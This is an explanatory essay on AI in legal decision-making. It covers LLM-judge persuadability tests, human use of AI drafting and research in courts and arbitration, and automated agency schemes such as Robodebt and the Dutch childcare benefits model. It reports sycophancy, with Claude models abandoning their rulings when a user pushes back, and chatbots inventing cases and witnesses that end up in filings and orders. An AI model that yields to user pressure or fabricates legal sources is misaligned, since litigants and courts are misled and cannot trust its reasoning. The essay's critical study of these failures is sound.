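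These models date from 2024, and newer ones are steadier. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested 20 set-ups on cases that had divided real courts, having each decide repeatedly from the facts alone. Large commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 gave their usual answer between 89% and 97% of the time, while the least steady small models did so just over 70% of the time. A surprising amount of this stability disappeared once lawyers, or models playing lawyers, began to argue.

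### Persuading a machine

Judges have to hear both sides, which is pointless if nothing said could change their minds. But a judge who always sides with the more eloquent lawyer is also a bad one. Suttle and Lillis set out to measure where LLMs fall between these extremes. They took 15 cases on which appeal judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, the same number for each side of every case. For each trial, software picked a case and one argument for each party, always from two different advocates. The judge model read the facts, the legal issue and both arguments, then named a winner. The 20 judge set-ups included large and small models, and several used the same model with more or less reasoning. Together they made about 24,000 decisions.

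The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so neither advocate had the better case on average. If a judge model decided purely on the merits, two advocates who met many times should each win about half of their trials. Suttle and Lillis therefore define persuadability as the distance from an even split:

persuadability = |m1 − m2| / 2n

Here m1 and m2 are the numbers of trials each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. A score of 0 means they won equally often, and 0.5 means one of them always won. Adding 0.5 to the score gives the better advocate's share of wins.

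Every judge model was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more persuasive advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of trials. For the most unequal pair, the scores ran from 0.13 to 0.41, so the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% of trials before one judge model and in over 90% before another. The strongest was usually GPT-5.1 and the weakest GPT-4o. Before the most easily persuaded judge models, then, a litigant whose argument was written by the newer model would have beaten an opponent using the older one about nine times in ten, whichever side the litigant was on. Few rich litigants can count on such odds from hiring better lawyers in a case that divided an appeal court.

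A low score could mean that the model formed its own view of the case and held to it, or that it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, so the two advocates' arguments cancel out. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests to distinguish these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they let the model decide from the facts alone, then gave it the facts again with a single argument for the opposite result.

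| Judge model | Strongest advocate beat weakest | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Decision changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |

(The Gemini and Claude figures are for the larger of two reasoning budgets. Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro before the two further tests, so Suttle and Lillis used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for those.)

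The other columns show that GPT-5-nano was the weakest judge of the four, although it looks the firmest in the first column. Reversing the order changed its decision in 58% of trials, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss, and a single argument was usually enough to change its answer. It accepted almost any argument, and its decisions were close to random when there were two advocates. Gemini had a similar score in the first column but rarely changed its answer in either of the other tests, which suggests that it was not simply following the arguments it was given.

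Claude changed its answer only 11% of the time when the researchers simply gave it an argument for the other side, but 55% of the time when the conversation included its own earlier decision followed by a user arguing against it. All four Claude set-ups reacted in this way. Suttle and Lillis link the effect to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, which training for helpfulness can encourage. In court, letting one party reply to a model's draft ruling could therefore help that party more than anything it said before the ruling.

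Even the most consistent model in the order test changed its decision in one trial out of nine because of the order, which has no legal significance. Human judges have a related weakness. In a study of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Wills notes that the order of evidence can sway even professionals in criminal cases. A court can guard against this more easily with a machine, because it could run every case in both orders and pass those with conflicting results to a person.

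The kind of argument that persuades a model also matters. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o argue against a copy of itself that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case, and did the same with GPT-5.1. The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin. The models therefore respond to legal content to some extent, but presentation may also matter a good deal. It is harder to say how persuadable a good judge should be. The right score is presumably above zero, but nobody seems to have calculated the same score for human judges, so there is no benchmark.

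### Should a judge be a formalist?

Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o's closer adherence to the law made it a worse judge. They see the human judges' "apparent weakness" as a strength, because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and that hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than professionals do. Norton (2025), a US bankruptcy judge, found this part of the paper very funny. Posner made the comparison again in an April 2026 lecture, asking "Would you want law students to be judges?", as reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

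The argument from students is weaker than it sounds, because students can lack experience of trials, witnesses and the consequences of their rulings without being wrong wherever they differ from judges. For example, if students were less likely than judges to accept bribes, nobody would conclude that refusing bribes is a mistake.

The war crimes experiment also did not test the kind of judgement that Posner and Saran defend. Judges have good reason to bend a rule when the facts expose a gap in it, as with the tenant in hospital or the ambulance that drives into a park closed to vehicles. But Spamann and Klöhn varied details about the defendant that had no bearing on the appeal. A judge who is more lenient with a war crimes defendant because he comes across well may be using judgement gained from long experience, or she may just like him. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations,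 and defendants who come across badly have reason to prefer GPT-4o.

The car accident case also complicates the defence of human judges. There the judges showed no bias towards the more sympathetic party, so compassion for a particular person does not explain why they departed from the law. They leaned towards injured passengers in general and towards an old rule that South Dakota does not use. Perhaps some of them thought caps on damages were unjust. Many people would agree, but a legislature had enacted the cap, and a judge who avoids it by choosing the other state's law overrides that legislature without having to admit it.

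Katz and Zamir's results support a better argument against machine formalism. Legislators write general rules expecting that whoever applies them will relax them in unusual cases. If they knew that a machine would apply every word, they would have to foresee the ambulance, the memorial truck and the hospital bed, and write an exception for each. A human judge can give most weight to the rule and some to the circumstances. Katz and Zamir found that the models could not do this, and when they changed the instruction, the models stopped giving weight to the rule.

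How much this matters depends on the type of case. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman's distinction between "equitable" justice, in which a judge uses discretion within accepted limits to decide an individual case, and "codified" justice, which applies standard procedures to a set of facts. A machine that never bends a rule would suit codified justice much better. Claude's draft of the war crimes summary recommended AI for cases where strict application is desirable and emotion might get in the way, and Posner and Saran inserted a note saying they doubted there were many. That seems too pessimistic, because courts handle a great many claims for unpaid invoices where there is a signed contract and no defence, and these need little more than strict application of the rules.

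Consistency has drawbacks, although it is usually a virtue. Katz and Zamir found much less variation between the models' decisions than between people's, so two tenants with the same facts would be more likely to get the same result. But disagreement among judges is how appeal courts learn that a question is open. If every trial court used the same model and it misread a statute, they would all make the same mistake, and no conflicting judgment would reveal it. Rizner's contract experiment also showed that consistency within one model does not mean consistency between models.

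Posner theorizes that the formalism comes from the judicial opinions models learn from. Judges write as if the law dictated the outcome and leave out whatever else influenced them, so models reproduce what he calls the "official story" of law rather than how judges really decide. This is plausible, but learning the official story is evidently not enough to make a model follow it. GPT-4.1 presumably learned from much the same opinions as GPT-5, yet it applied the wrong state's law in half of the car accident cases.

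The experiments also support calling GPT-5 "formalist" only in cases where the researchers had a clear answer in mind, where it followed the law without exception. Suttle and Lillis tested its close successor, GPT-5.1, as a judge on cases that had split real courts. At the model's lower reasoning setting, the strongest advocate beat the weakest about 73% of the time, and the higher setting was only slightly better. The stated rules didn't settle these cases, and the advocate's skill helped decide them. A strong model may therefore be stricter than a human judge in clear cases but easily influenced in doubtful ones, and a legal system that adopted it for its strictness would also have to accept that influence.

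### What written cases leave out

Each of these experiments provided the facts in writing, already settled. In a real trial over the car accident, the driver might claim that a dog ran into the road, and the passenger might exaggerate his back pain. Someone has to decide whom to believe, which can mean asking a question that neither lawyer thought of and watching how the witness handles it. An LLM could read the transcript, but it would depend on the questions other people had asked. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme acknowledge a similar limit in their study, where the models had five paragraphs and the real courts had the full record and complete briefs.

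The human judges also worked under artificial conditions. They had fifty minutes, which is generous for an experiment but less than a federal judge can normally take. In court, a judge can also ask a law clerk to research an unfamiliar point and hear lawyers explain why South Dakota's test differs from Wyoming's. The judges' decisions in the experiment would not affect an injured passenger or be reviewed by a higher court. The 52% figure probably makes the judges look worse than they are in court, while GPT-5 was working close to its best because the prompt contained all it needed.

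Paar (2026), in *Justice Not Found*, objects to the whole comparison. She argues that judging involves more than presenting the facts, summarising the evidence and stating the law, all of which an AI system can do in the way a judge does. Others accept machines for some of the work. A paper by Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026), proposes a way to identify the parts of a court's workflow where high-performing models would not offend due process. The experiments would support dividing the work in this way, because working out which state's law governs a crash is a different task from deciding whether the driver is lying, and success at the first is no evidence of ability at the second.

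A judge's reasons also have to be connected to her decision, or there is little point in appealing against them. Posner doubts that LLMs' reasons are connected to their decisions, because the plausible arguments they write may have nothing to do with what produced the answer. Suttle and Lillis found that a model occasionally named a winner that contradicted its reasoning. Human judges rationalise too, and Posner's work on the official story suggests that they do it often. But a human judge can face questions about her decision afterwards and, in a bad enough case, lose her job.

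Posner told his audience that where a case could go either way, he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it". Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recount that James Shull, a judge in Virginia, tossed a coin to settle a hard child custody dispute, and the state's Supreme Court permanently removed him from the bench. If he had asked an unstable model instead, the losing parent would have received several pages of sound legal analysis, and would have had to run the same question another 19 times to discover how much the decision depended on chance.

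## How courts and arbitrators use AI now

Researchers in these experiments let a model decide cases outright, which few judges admit to doing. Judges who use AI usually give it only part of the work, such as finding precedents or summarising testimony. To see where that could affect the outcome, suppose a warehouse worker sues her employer for unpaid overtime in an American federal court. Lawyers for both sides file briefs that argue the law and cite earlier cases. In the judge's office, known as chambers, a law clerk (often a recent graduate) researches the law, summarises the evidence and may write the first draft of the ruling. The judge hears the lawyers, decides who wins, edits the draft and signs it.

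An LLM can do some of the work at every stage before the judge signs, and whoever handles the case next may not know that it did. The judge cannot check everything without redoing the work she employs a clerk to do.

### What judges say they do

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University survey, has the best figures. It went by email in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges, and 112 responded. Of those who responded, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders, and two used it to "make decisions", a phrase the questionnaire did not define.

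In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), Linna said that a random sample provides a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. But 78% of the judges sampled did not respond, and the margin of error, about nine percentage points either way, accounts only for chance in which judges were selected. Of the 112 who responded, 69 (62%) had used AI. If none of the other 390 had, the figure for the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but if nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to have used AI, the figure would be about 38%, far outside the stated margin.

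The survey is therefore good evidence that many federal judges have tried AI and that daily use was still unusual in late 2025. It can't show how many let a model make decisions. Even if the respondents were typical, two out of 110 could mean anywhere from a handful of judges nationwide to about a hundred.

Some answers also conflict. Fifteen judges who had reported using a listed tool later ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including three who used one every week. They may not have been thinking of the AI search inside Westlaw, a legal database that was the most widely used tool on the list. Judges knew even less about AI use by their staff, including the clerks who write many of the drafts. Forty-five percent reported that nobody else in chambers used AI, but some wrote that they weren't sure, and about a quarter had no official policy on it.

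Most American judges work in state courts, which the survey did not cover. New York's court system has tried Microsoft's Copilot with more than 200 judges and staff. Researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges from ten states, all early adopters, for the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* (2026). All the judges agreed that they must remain "the deciders". Several treated AI like an intern and gave it only questions whose answers they roughly knew, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. Some had tried drafting opinions with it, but only after deciding the case themselves. These habits are sensible and much like Lord Justice Birss's, but the interviews cannot show how common they are, because they covered only 13 early adopters describing their own conduct.

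### What arrives with the filings

A judge who does not use AI can still sign an order that contains its errors. In March 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court heard an appeal by Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for murder and had been refused a new trial by the trial judge. Chief Justice Nels Peterson told the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, that the judge's order cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the point they were cited for. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don’t exist* (2026) reports that Leslie denied that the state had prepared those citations and said she had written an order, which was then revised.

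American trial judges often ask one side to submit a proposed order, and this judge had used the prosecution's. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) links to both documents. The proposal has 37 pages and the signed order has 33, so somebody evidently shortened it without looking up the cases. Payne's lawyer said after a closer look that AI had clearly written the text, but he does not seem to have raised the problem before the Chief Justice did. The district attorney's office already had a policy against using AI. It later withdrew nine citations and Leslie apologised, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta prosecutor apologizes to court*.

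Invented citations have become common in filings by lawyers and by people who represent themselves. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that researchers put the number of cases with errors caused by AI at more than 1,000. The estimate includes only errors that somebody noticed, and it dates from June 2026, so the total is presumably higher now. Penalties vary widely. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer to Pay $2,500 in Sanctions Over AI-Written Brief* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court fined one lawyer $2,500 for a brief written largely or entirely by AI, while a lawyer in Oregon had to pay $110,000.

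The threat of a penalty does not always stop false citations. Before Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed the petition, the justices pointed out its false citations and asked for a corrected version. Less than 12 hours later, the plaintiffs filed a declaration citing at least four more cases that do not exist.

A clerk can identify a nonexistent case in seconds by searching a legal database. Invented evidence takes longer to detect because someone has to check the trial record. In New Mexico, a defence lawyer's brief in a murder appeal described police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. In the overtime case, a brief could misstate what a supervisor said about the worker's hours and cite a page number for it. The employer's lawyer would probably notice an error that hurt the employer, but if the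 worker had no lawyer, an error in the employer's favour might well go unnoticed.

### Research and summaries

Judges and clerks who use AI usually use it for research. One judge in the Northwestern survey described a clerk who had finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system to write one on the same question. The AI memo cited eleven cases, ten of them fake. The AI tools in legal databases search real cases, so they invent citations less often.

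Several judges interviewed for the National Center for State Courts had stopped using AI for research because checking the results took as long as doing the research themselves. Yet research was the most popular use in the survey. Many judges may use these tools only to find a few cases that they then read, or they may check the results less than the early adopters do.

Summaries are riskier, because people use them to avoid reading the original. Another judge in the survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A judge who had sat through the trial would spot this at once, but one working from the written record of a hearing someone else conducted might not.

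Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, tried using AI for both summarising and drafting on a trial about the state's election law. The trial had about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes how his staff timed themselves summarising testimony. A common rule of thumb is that a trained person summarises about 25 pages an hour, but his clerks and interns were much slower. Merlin, a document search system that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, described the state's procedure for voting from a car within seconds. The comparison was uneven, because an intern had to describe the procedure from one witness's testimony on one day, while Merlin could search everything. Rodriguez thought the intern's summary would have been more useful in an opinion.

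He waited until he had published his ruling before asking Merlin to draft a version of one part of it. The first draft was 12 pages long, of which two or three were relevant. He then wrote a much longer prompt that asked only for findings of fact. Merlin produced ten pages of specific and accurate examples, which impressed him.

Rodriguez estimated in Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) that with such tools the parties could have had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. He timed his staff's work but never turned an AI draft into a finished ruling, so nobody knows how long the checking would have taken.

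Rodriguez's second prompt also shows how much a judge may contribute to a draft that looks like the machine's work. He told Merlin to show how the disputed section "has limited the plaintiff organizations' free speech", which made sense because he had already ruled for the plaintiffs on that point. If he had written the prompt before making up his mind, Merlin would have collected evidence for only one side, and the accurate citations would have made the result look thorough. Merlin's first draft used the legal test that the plaintiffs proposed. Rodriguez had chosen the same test himself, but he suspected that Merlin used it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If he is right, a party could influence a judge's AI system through the number of briefs it files.

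A judge who tests AI on a case only after ruling can still be suspected of using it improperly. In February 2026, Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, questioned in a footnote whether Rodriguez had used AI improperly in an election case. Zeller objects in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI* that the article Jones cited does not support this, because Rodriguez wrote in it that he ran his prompts only after publishing the decision.

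### The hearing

Judges can check whether a lawyer understands a brief by asking about it. Judge Nancy Rosenstengel tried this in November 2026 at a hearing in an employment case in East St Louis, Illinois. The plaintiff's lawyer typed nearly all of the judge's questions into a chatbot on his phone and read out the answers. He continued after she told him to argue the case himself. The Straits Times' *US judge bars lawyers from using AI in her courtroom* quotes her finding that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the Court".

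On 30 November, a federal judge issued an order barring lawyers and people representing themselves from using AI when presenting an argument to her or during a trial. She did not penalise a lawyer who maintained that he had used AI responsibly (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*).

The order applies only in one judge's courtroom, and lawyers can still prepare with AI beforehand. But it preserves what the judge can learn by questioning a lawyer. When she asks why the worker's breaks should count as working time, the lawyer's hesitation or concession shows her where the argument is weak. If the lawyer reads out a chatbot's answer, she learns only what she could have learned by asking the chatbot herself. The order may be hard on people without lawyers, who have no training in answering a judge and might have gained the most from AI help.

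### Drafts that nobody reviewed

Two federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 because of AI errors. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had issued a flawed opinion in June. When the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for an explanation, Neals blamed an intern's use of AI and said he had banned the technology in his chambers. He added that the intern's law school already prohibited AI in internships. The school's rule did not prevent the error, just as the rule in the Georgia prosecutor's office had not prevented the one there.

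In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. His order named parties who were not in the lawsuit, quoted passages that were not in the law and relied on declarations by people who did not exist. He replaced the order without explanation, and the new version still cited a nonexistent case. Stieber (2026), in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, reports that Wingate later told the courts' administrative office that a law clerk had drafted the order with AI and that the draft had not been through his usual review.

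In August 2025 Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order that kept parts of the law blocked while the case continued. Mississippi appealed and asked for a different judge. At the hearing a year later, a Fifth Circuit judge asked whether the court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). Wingate had called the errors clerical and said they did not affect his core reasoning. Nobody can really test that claim, because the only evidence of his reasoning is a text he may not have written.

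On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to another judge. The AI errors were in the earlier order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). The court faulted the injunction mainly for its legal analysis. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, anyone who asks a court to strike down a whole law on free speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Wingate had skipped most of that comparison. The invented material mattered more in the decision to reassign the case than in the decision to vacate the injunction. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the court as saying that an objective observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial.

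Judge Smith, who wrote the opinion, said that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law to serve a policy agenda. He meant the remark as an insult, but it raises a real difficulty. An appeal court can ask whether a judge who misread a precedent was careless or biased, but if a clerk's software wrote the passage and the judge never read it, there may be no human reason for the error.

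Dechert reports that an Oklahoma state judge told an investigator he had used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he drafted cited two cases that do not exist.

All these orders were noticed because they contained fabrications that anyone could check. An unread draft that cited only real cases would probably have gone unnoticed, so the known failures are weak evidence of how often judges leave the decision to a draft.

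Other judges draft with AI openly. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses it for first drafts of orders. Three judges quoted by Minnesota Lawyer (2026) also draft with its help but say it does not decide how they rule. One of them, Patterson, said it saves time compared with starting from scratch. An AI draft saves time if the judge has already decided who should win. If she hasn't, she will read a finished argument for one result before considering the other, and may adopt that result because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence.

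### Systems built to write the decision

General chatbots were not designed for judges, but several newer systems were. In all of them a person still signs:

| System | What it produces | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned Hand (Michigan, Los Angeles) | Summaries, memos and draft rulings | The judge |
| MARIA (Brazil's Supreme Federal Court) | Summaries and draft reports on cases | The judge |
| Shenzhen court system (China) | Draft judgments, among other documents | The judge or panel |
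| American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | A draft award with reasons | A human arbitrator |
| Estonia's "robot judge" | Nothing, since it was never built | Human judges |

The Estonian system is the most famous of the five. In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia's justice ministry wanted an AI system to decide claims of less than €7,000, with a right of appeal to a human judge. The story spread through newspapers and academic articles for years. In February 2022 the ministry published a statement headed "Estonia does not develop AI Judge", which denied that the Estonian public sector had had such a project or even an ambition to start one. The ministry did want to automate procedural steps, possibly including some procedural decisions, but that is very different from deciding the claims themselves.

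Learned Hand, an American start-up named after a judge, sells a platform for judges and their staff. Michigan's Supreme Court adopted it in 2025, and the Los Angeles Superior Court, one of the largest trial courts in the world, has been piloting it. The software could save a trial judge in Los Angeles far more time than a supreme court justice, because she may have hundreds of cases and little help. But her drafts are also far less likely to be read by anyone else before they take effect, whereas a supreme court takes relatively few cases and has several justices and their clerks to read each draft.

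Brazil's national guidelines leave responsibility for the final decision with the judge, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. China has a longer history of court automation. Its Supreme People's Court similarly declared in December 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, that AI output is only for reference, and that judges may choose whether to use it. In 2024, Shenzhen's intermediate court launched a system that uses an LLM to help with everything from accepting a case to drafting the judgment.

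Chinese courts have also used software that compares a judge's draft with past rulings and warns of unusual outcomes. In July 2022, five months before that declaration, the South China Morning Post reported that judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. A judge under such a rule keeps her formal authority, since she can overrule the machine. But only disagreement requires an explanation, which her superiors may read, much as HUD's staff had to write more to keep a regulation than to delete it. On paper, the 2022 declaration leaves judges freer to disagree. Whether a Chinese judge feels free to ignore a warning probably depends more on how her court evaluates her.

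The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit organisation that administers private disputes, has come closest to having a machine decide cases. In arbitration, a person the parties agree on decides the dispute instead of a court, and the decision, called an award, binds them. In November 2025 the association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing, which is used only if both sides consent. The system summarises each side's claims and lets the parties correct the summary. It then evaluates the evidence and drafts an award with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs.

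With this design, the parties know that a machine is involved and can catch an invented witness before it affects the result, which deals with two problems that courts still have. Construction disputes decided on documents alone also don't require anyone to judge whether a witness is lying, at least where the documents agree. A subcontractor who wants $40,000 for extra concrete may reasonably prefer a quick decision by this method to a year of waiting.

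But an arbitrator has to review a draft more carefully than a judge does, because courts can correct few of an arbitrator's mistakes. The losing party in a court case can usually appeal on the ground that the judge got the law wrong. American courts can set aside an arbitrator's award for reasons such as corruption, bias or exceeding the powers that the parties granted, but not for an ordinary mistake of law or fact. If Wingate had been an arbitrator, Mississippi would have needed one of those grounds. If the arbitrator in the concrete dispute approves a draft that misreads the contract, the subcontractor will most likely have to accept the result.

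## Automated decisions by government agencies

Most legal decisions never reach a judge or an arbitrator. A government agency grants the pension, assesses the tax, refuses the visa or issues the fine, and the person concerned usually accepts the result or complains to the same agency. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) alone had 600,000 benefit claims pending in July 2026, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. That is far more than the number of civil cases filed in all federal trial courts in a typical year. Agencies cannot give each case the attention a court gives a trial, and they were using computers to get through the work long before LLMs existed.

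Before a computer can apply a legal rule, someone has to turn the rule into a data field, a threshold and a letter. On a road in England with a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, a camera records a number plate and a speed, and the system holds no other information about the journey. Software compares the speed with a threshold, which police guidance generally suggests should be 35, so a driver doing 33 has broken the law but gets no letter. Above the threshold, a letter goes to the car's registered keeper, who may not have been driving and has to name the driver.

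Parliament did not choose the threshold of 35. Someone in an agency usually makes such choices once, for everybody. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes about a person with no human judgement, or only nominal judgement, as when an employee merely clicks to approve it. In Australia, a badly chosen data field led the government to claim A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis.

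### Robodebt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, while employers gave the tax office a total for the year, often without exact dates of employment. Between July 2015 and November 2019, in the scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department's software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights. Where the result was higher than the person had reported, the software treated the difference as a sign of undeclared income.

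Suppose that a kitchen hand earned A$13,000 between July and December, then lost his job and lived on unemployment benefit until the end of June. He truthfully reported that he earned nothing while on benefit. But the software averaged the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year and counted A$500 of earnings in each. Suppose also that the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (the real scale had more steps).

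| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | Nothing |
| Earnings the software assumed | A$500 | A$500 |
| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to A$2,600, and a 10% penalty raises the debt to A$2,860, although he owes nothing. The error arises because the average gives the right total for the year but the wrong figure for every fortnight.

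The *Social Security Act 1991* based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, so that people would get help when they were earning little. A yearly average cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight unless other evidence shows that their earnings were steady. Many recipients' earnings were not steady, and experts had long known this, as the social security researcher Peter Whiteford points out in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

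The department could lawfully use a mismatch as a reason to ask questions, and for years it had done so. Each year, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove the debt. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme explained how hard this was in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The notices asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The designers left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

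Many people never saw a letter because it went to an old address. Failing to reply led to averaging, and replying could too. Recipients who logged on and confirmed their yearly total because it was correct were not warned that the software would divide it up and use it against them. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had been through the online system had debts based on averaging. The government eventually recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, according to Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The government cut their benefits, took their tax refunds and removed money from their bank accounts.

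Officials had reason to know that this was unlawful. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the software's business rules in 2017 and reported that they accurately captured the legal requirements. He had suspected a legal problem, but officials gave him a false explanation and he left the question out of his report.

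Appeals did not stop Robodebt either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because income averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish these decisions. A successful appeal usually changed only one debt, whereas Ms Reed's appeal in the scooter case could change how magistrates treat other riders.

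The scheme ended only after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. In November the government conceded the second case and stopped raising debts on averages alone. In its July report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. It recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, offer a clear route to review and let independent experts examine the algorithms.

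The government refunded or cancelled the debts in 2020 and settled a class action for about A$112 million in 2021. Claimants sought more after the Commission published documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million, which about 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Claimants can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 if they qualify, or have their losses assessed individually. Services Australia expects individual payments to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them can also claim if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

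The usual estimate of Robodebt's total cost is about A$2.4 billion. The breakdown in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* includes all the cancelled debts, but the government had never collected roughly A$1 billion of them. Without that sum, the refunds, settlements and legal costs still come to about A$1.4 billion. Ministers had expected the budget package to save A$1.7 billion.

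Few individuals have faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither person to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

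Robodebt's software did a simple calculation. It could not use language or interpret the *Social Security Act*, yet hundreds of thousands of people had to pay what it calculated. It had de facto authority because the department let its figure stand unless the recipient could overturn it. This is further evidence against Harari's assumption that authority goes to whoever is best with words. Senior officials had not lost control of the software, since they could have switched it off on any day in those four years. But when recipients phoned, staff had instructions to send them back to the website.

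### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands had a similar disaster in the same years, but its software selected applications for checks rather than calculating debts. Dutch parents can get a benefit that covers much of the cost of registered childcare, and they pay the rest. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parent was entitled to it. From 2013 it scored each new application with a risk classification model, trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand.

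One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data. A model of this kind can also reinforce its own mistakes. If officials check foreign parents more often, they will find more errors among them, and a model that learns from those findings will rate foreign parents as riskier still. According to Amnesty International, the officials who did the reviews knew that the computer had selected an application but were not told why it had scored highly. Knowing only this could bias them against the applicant.

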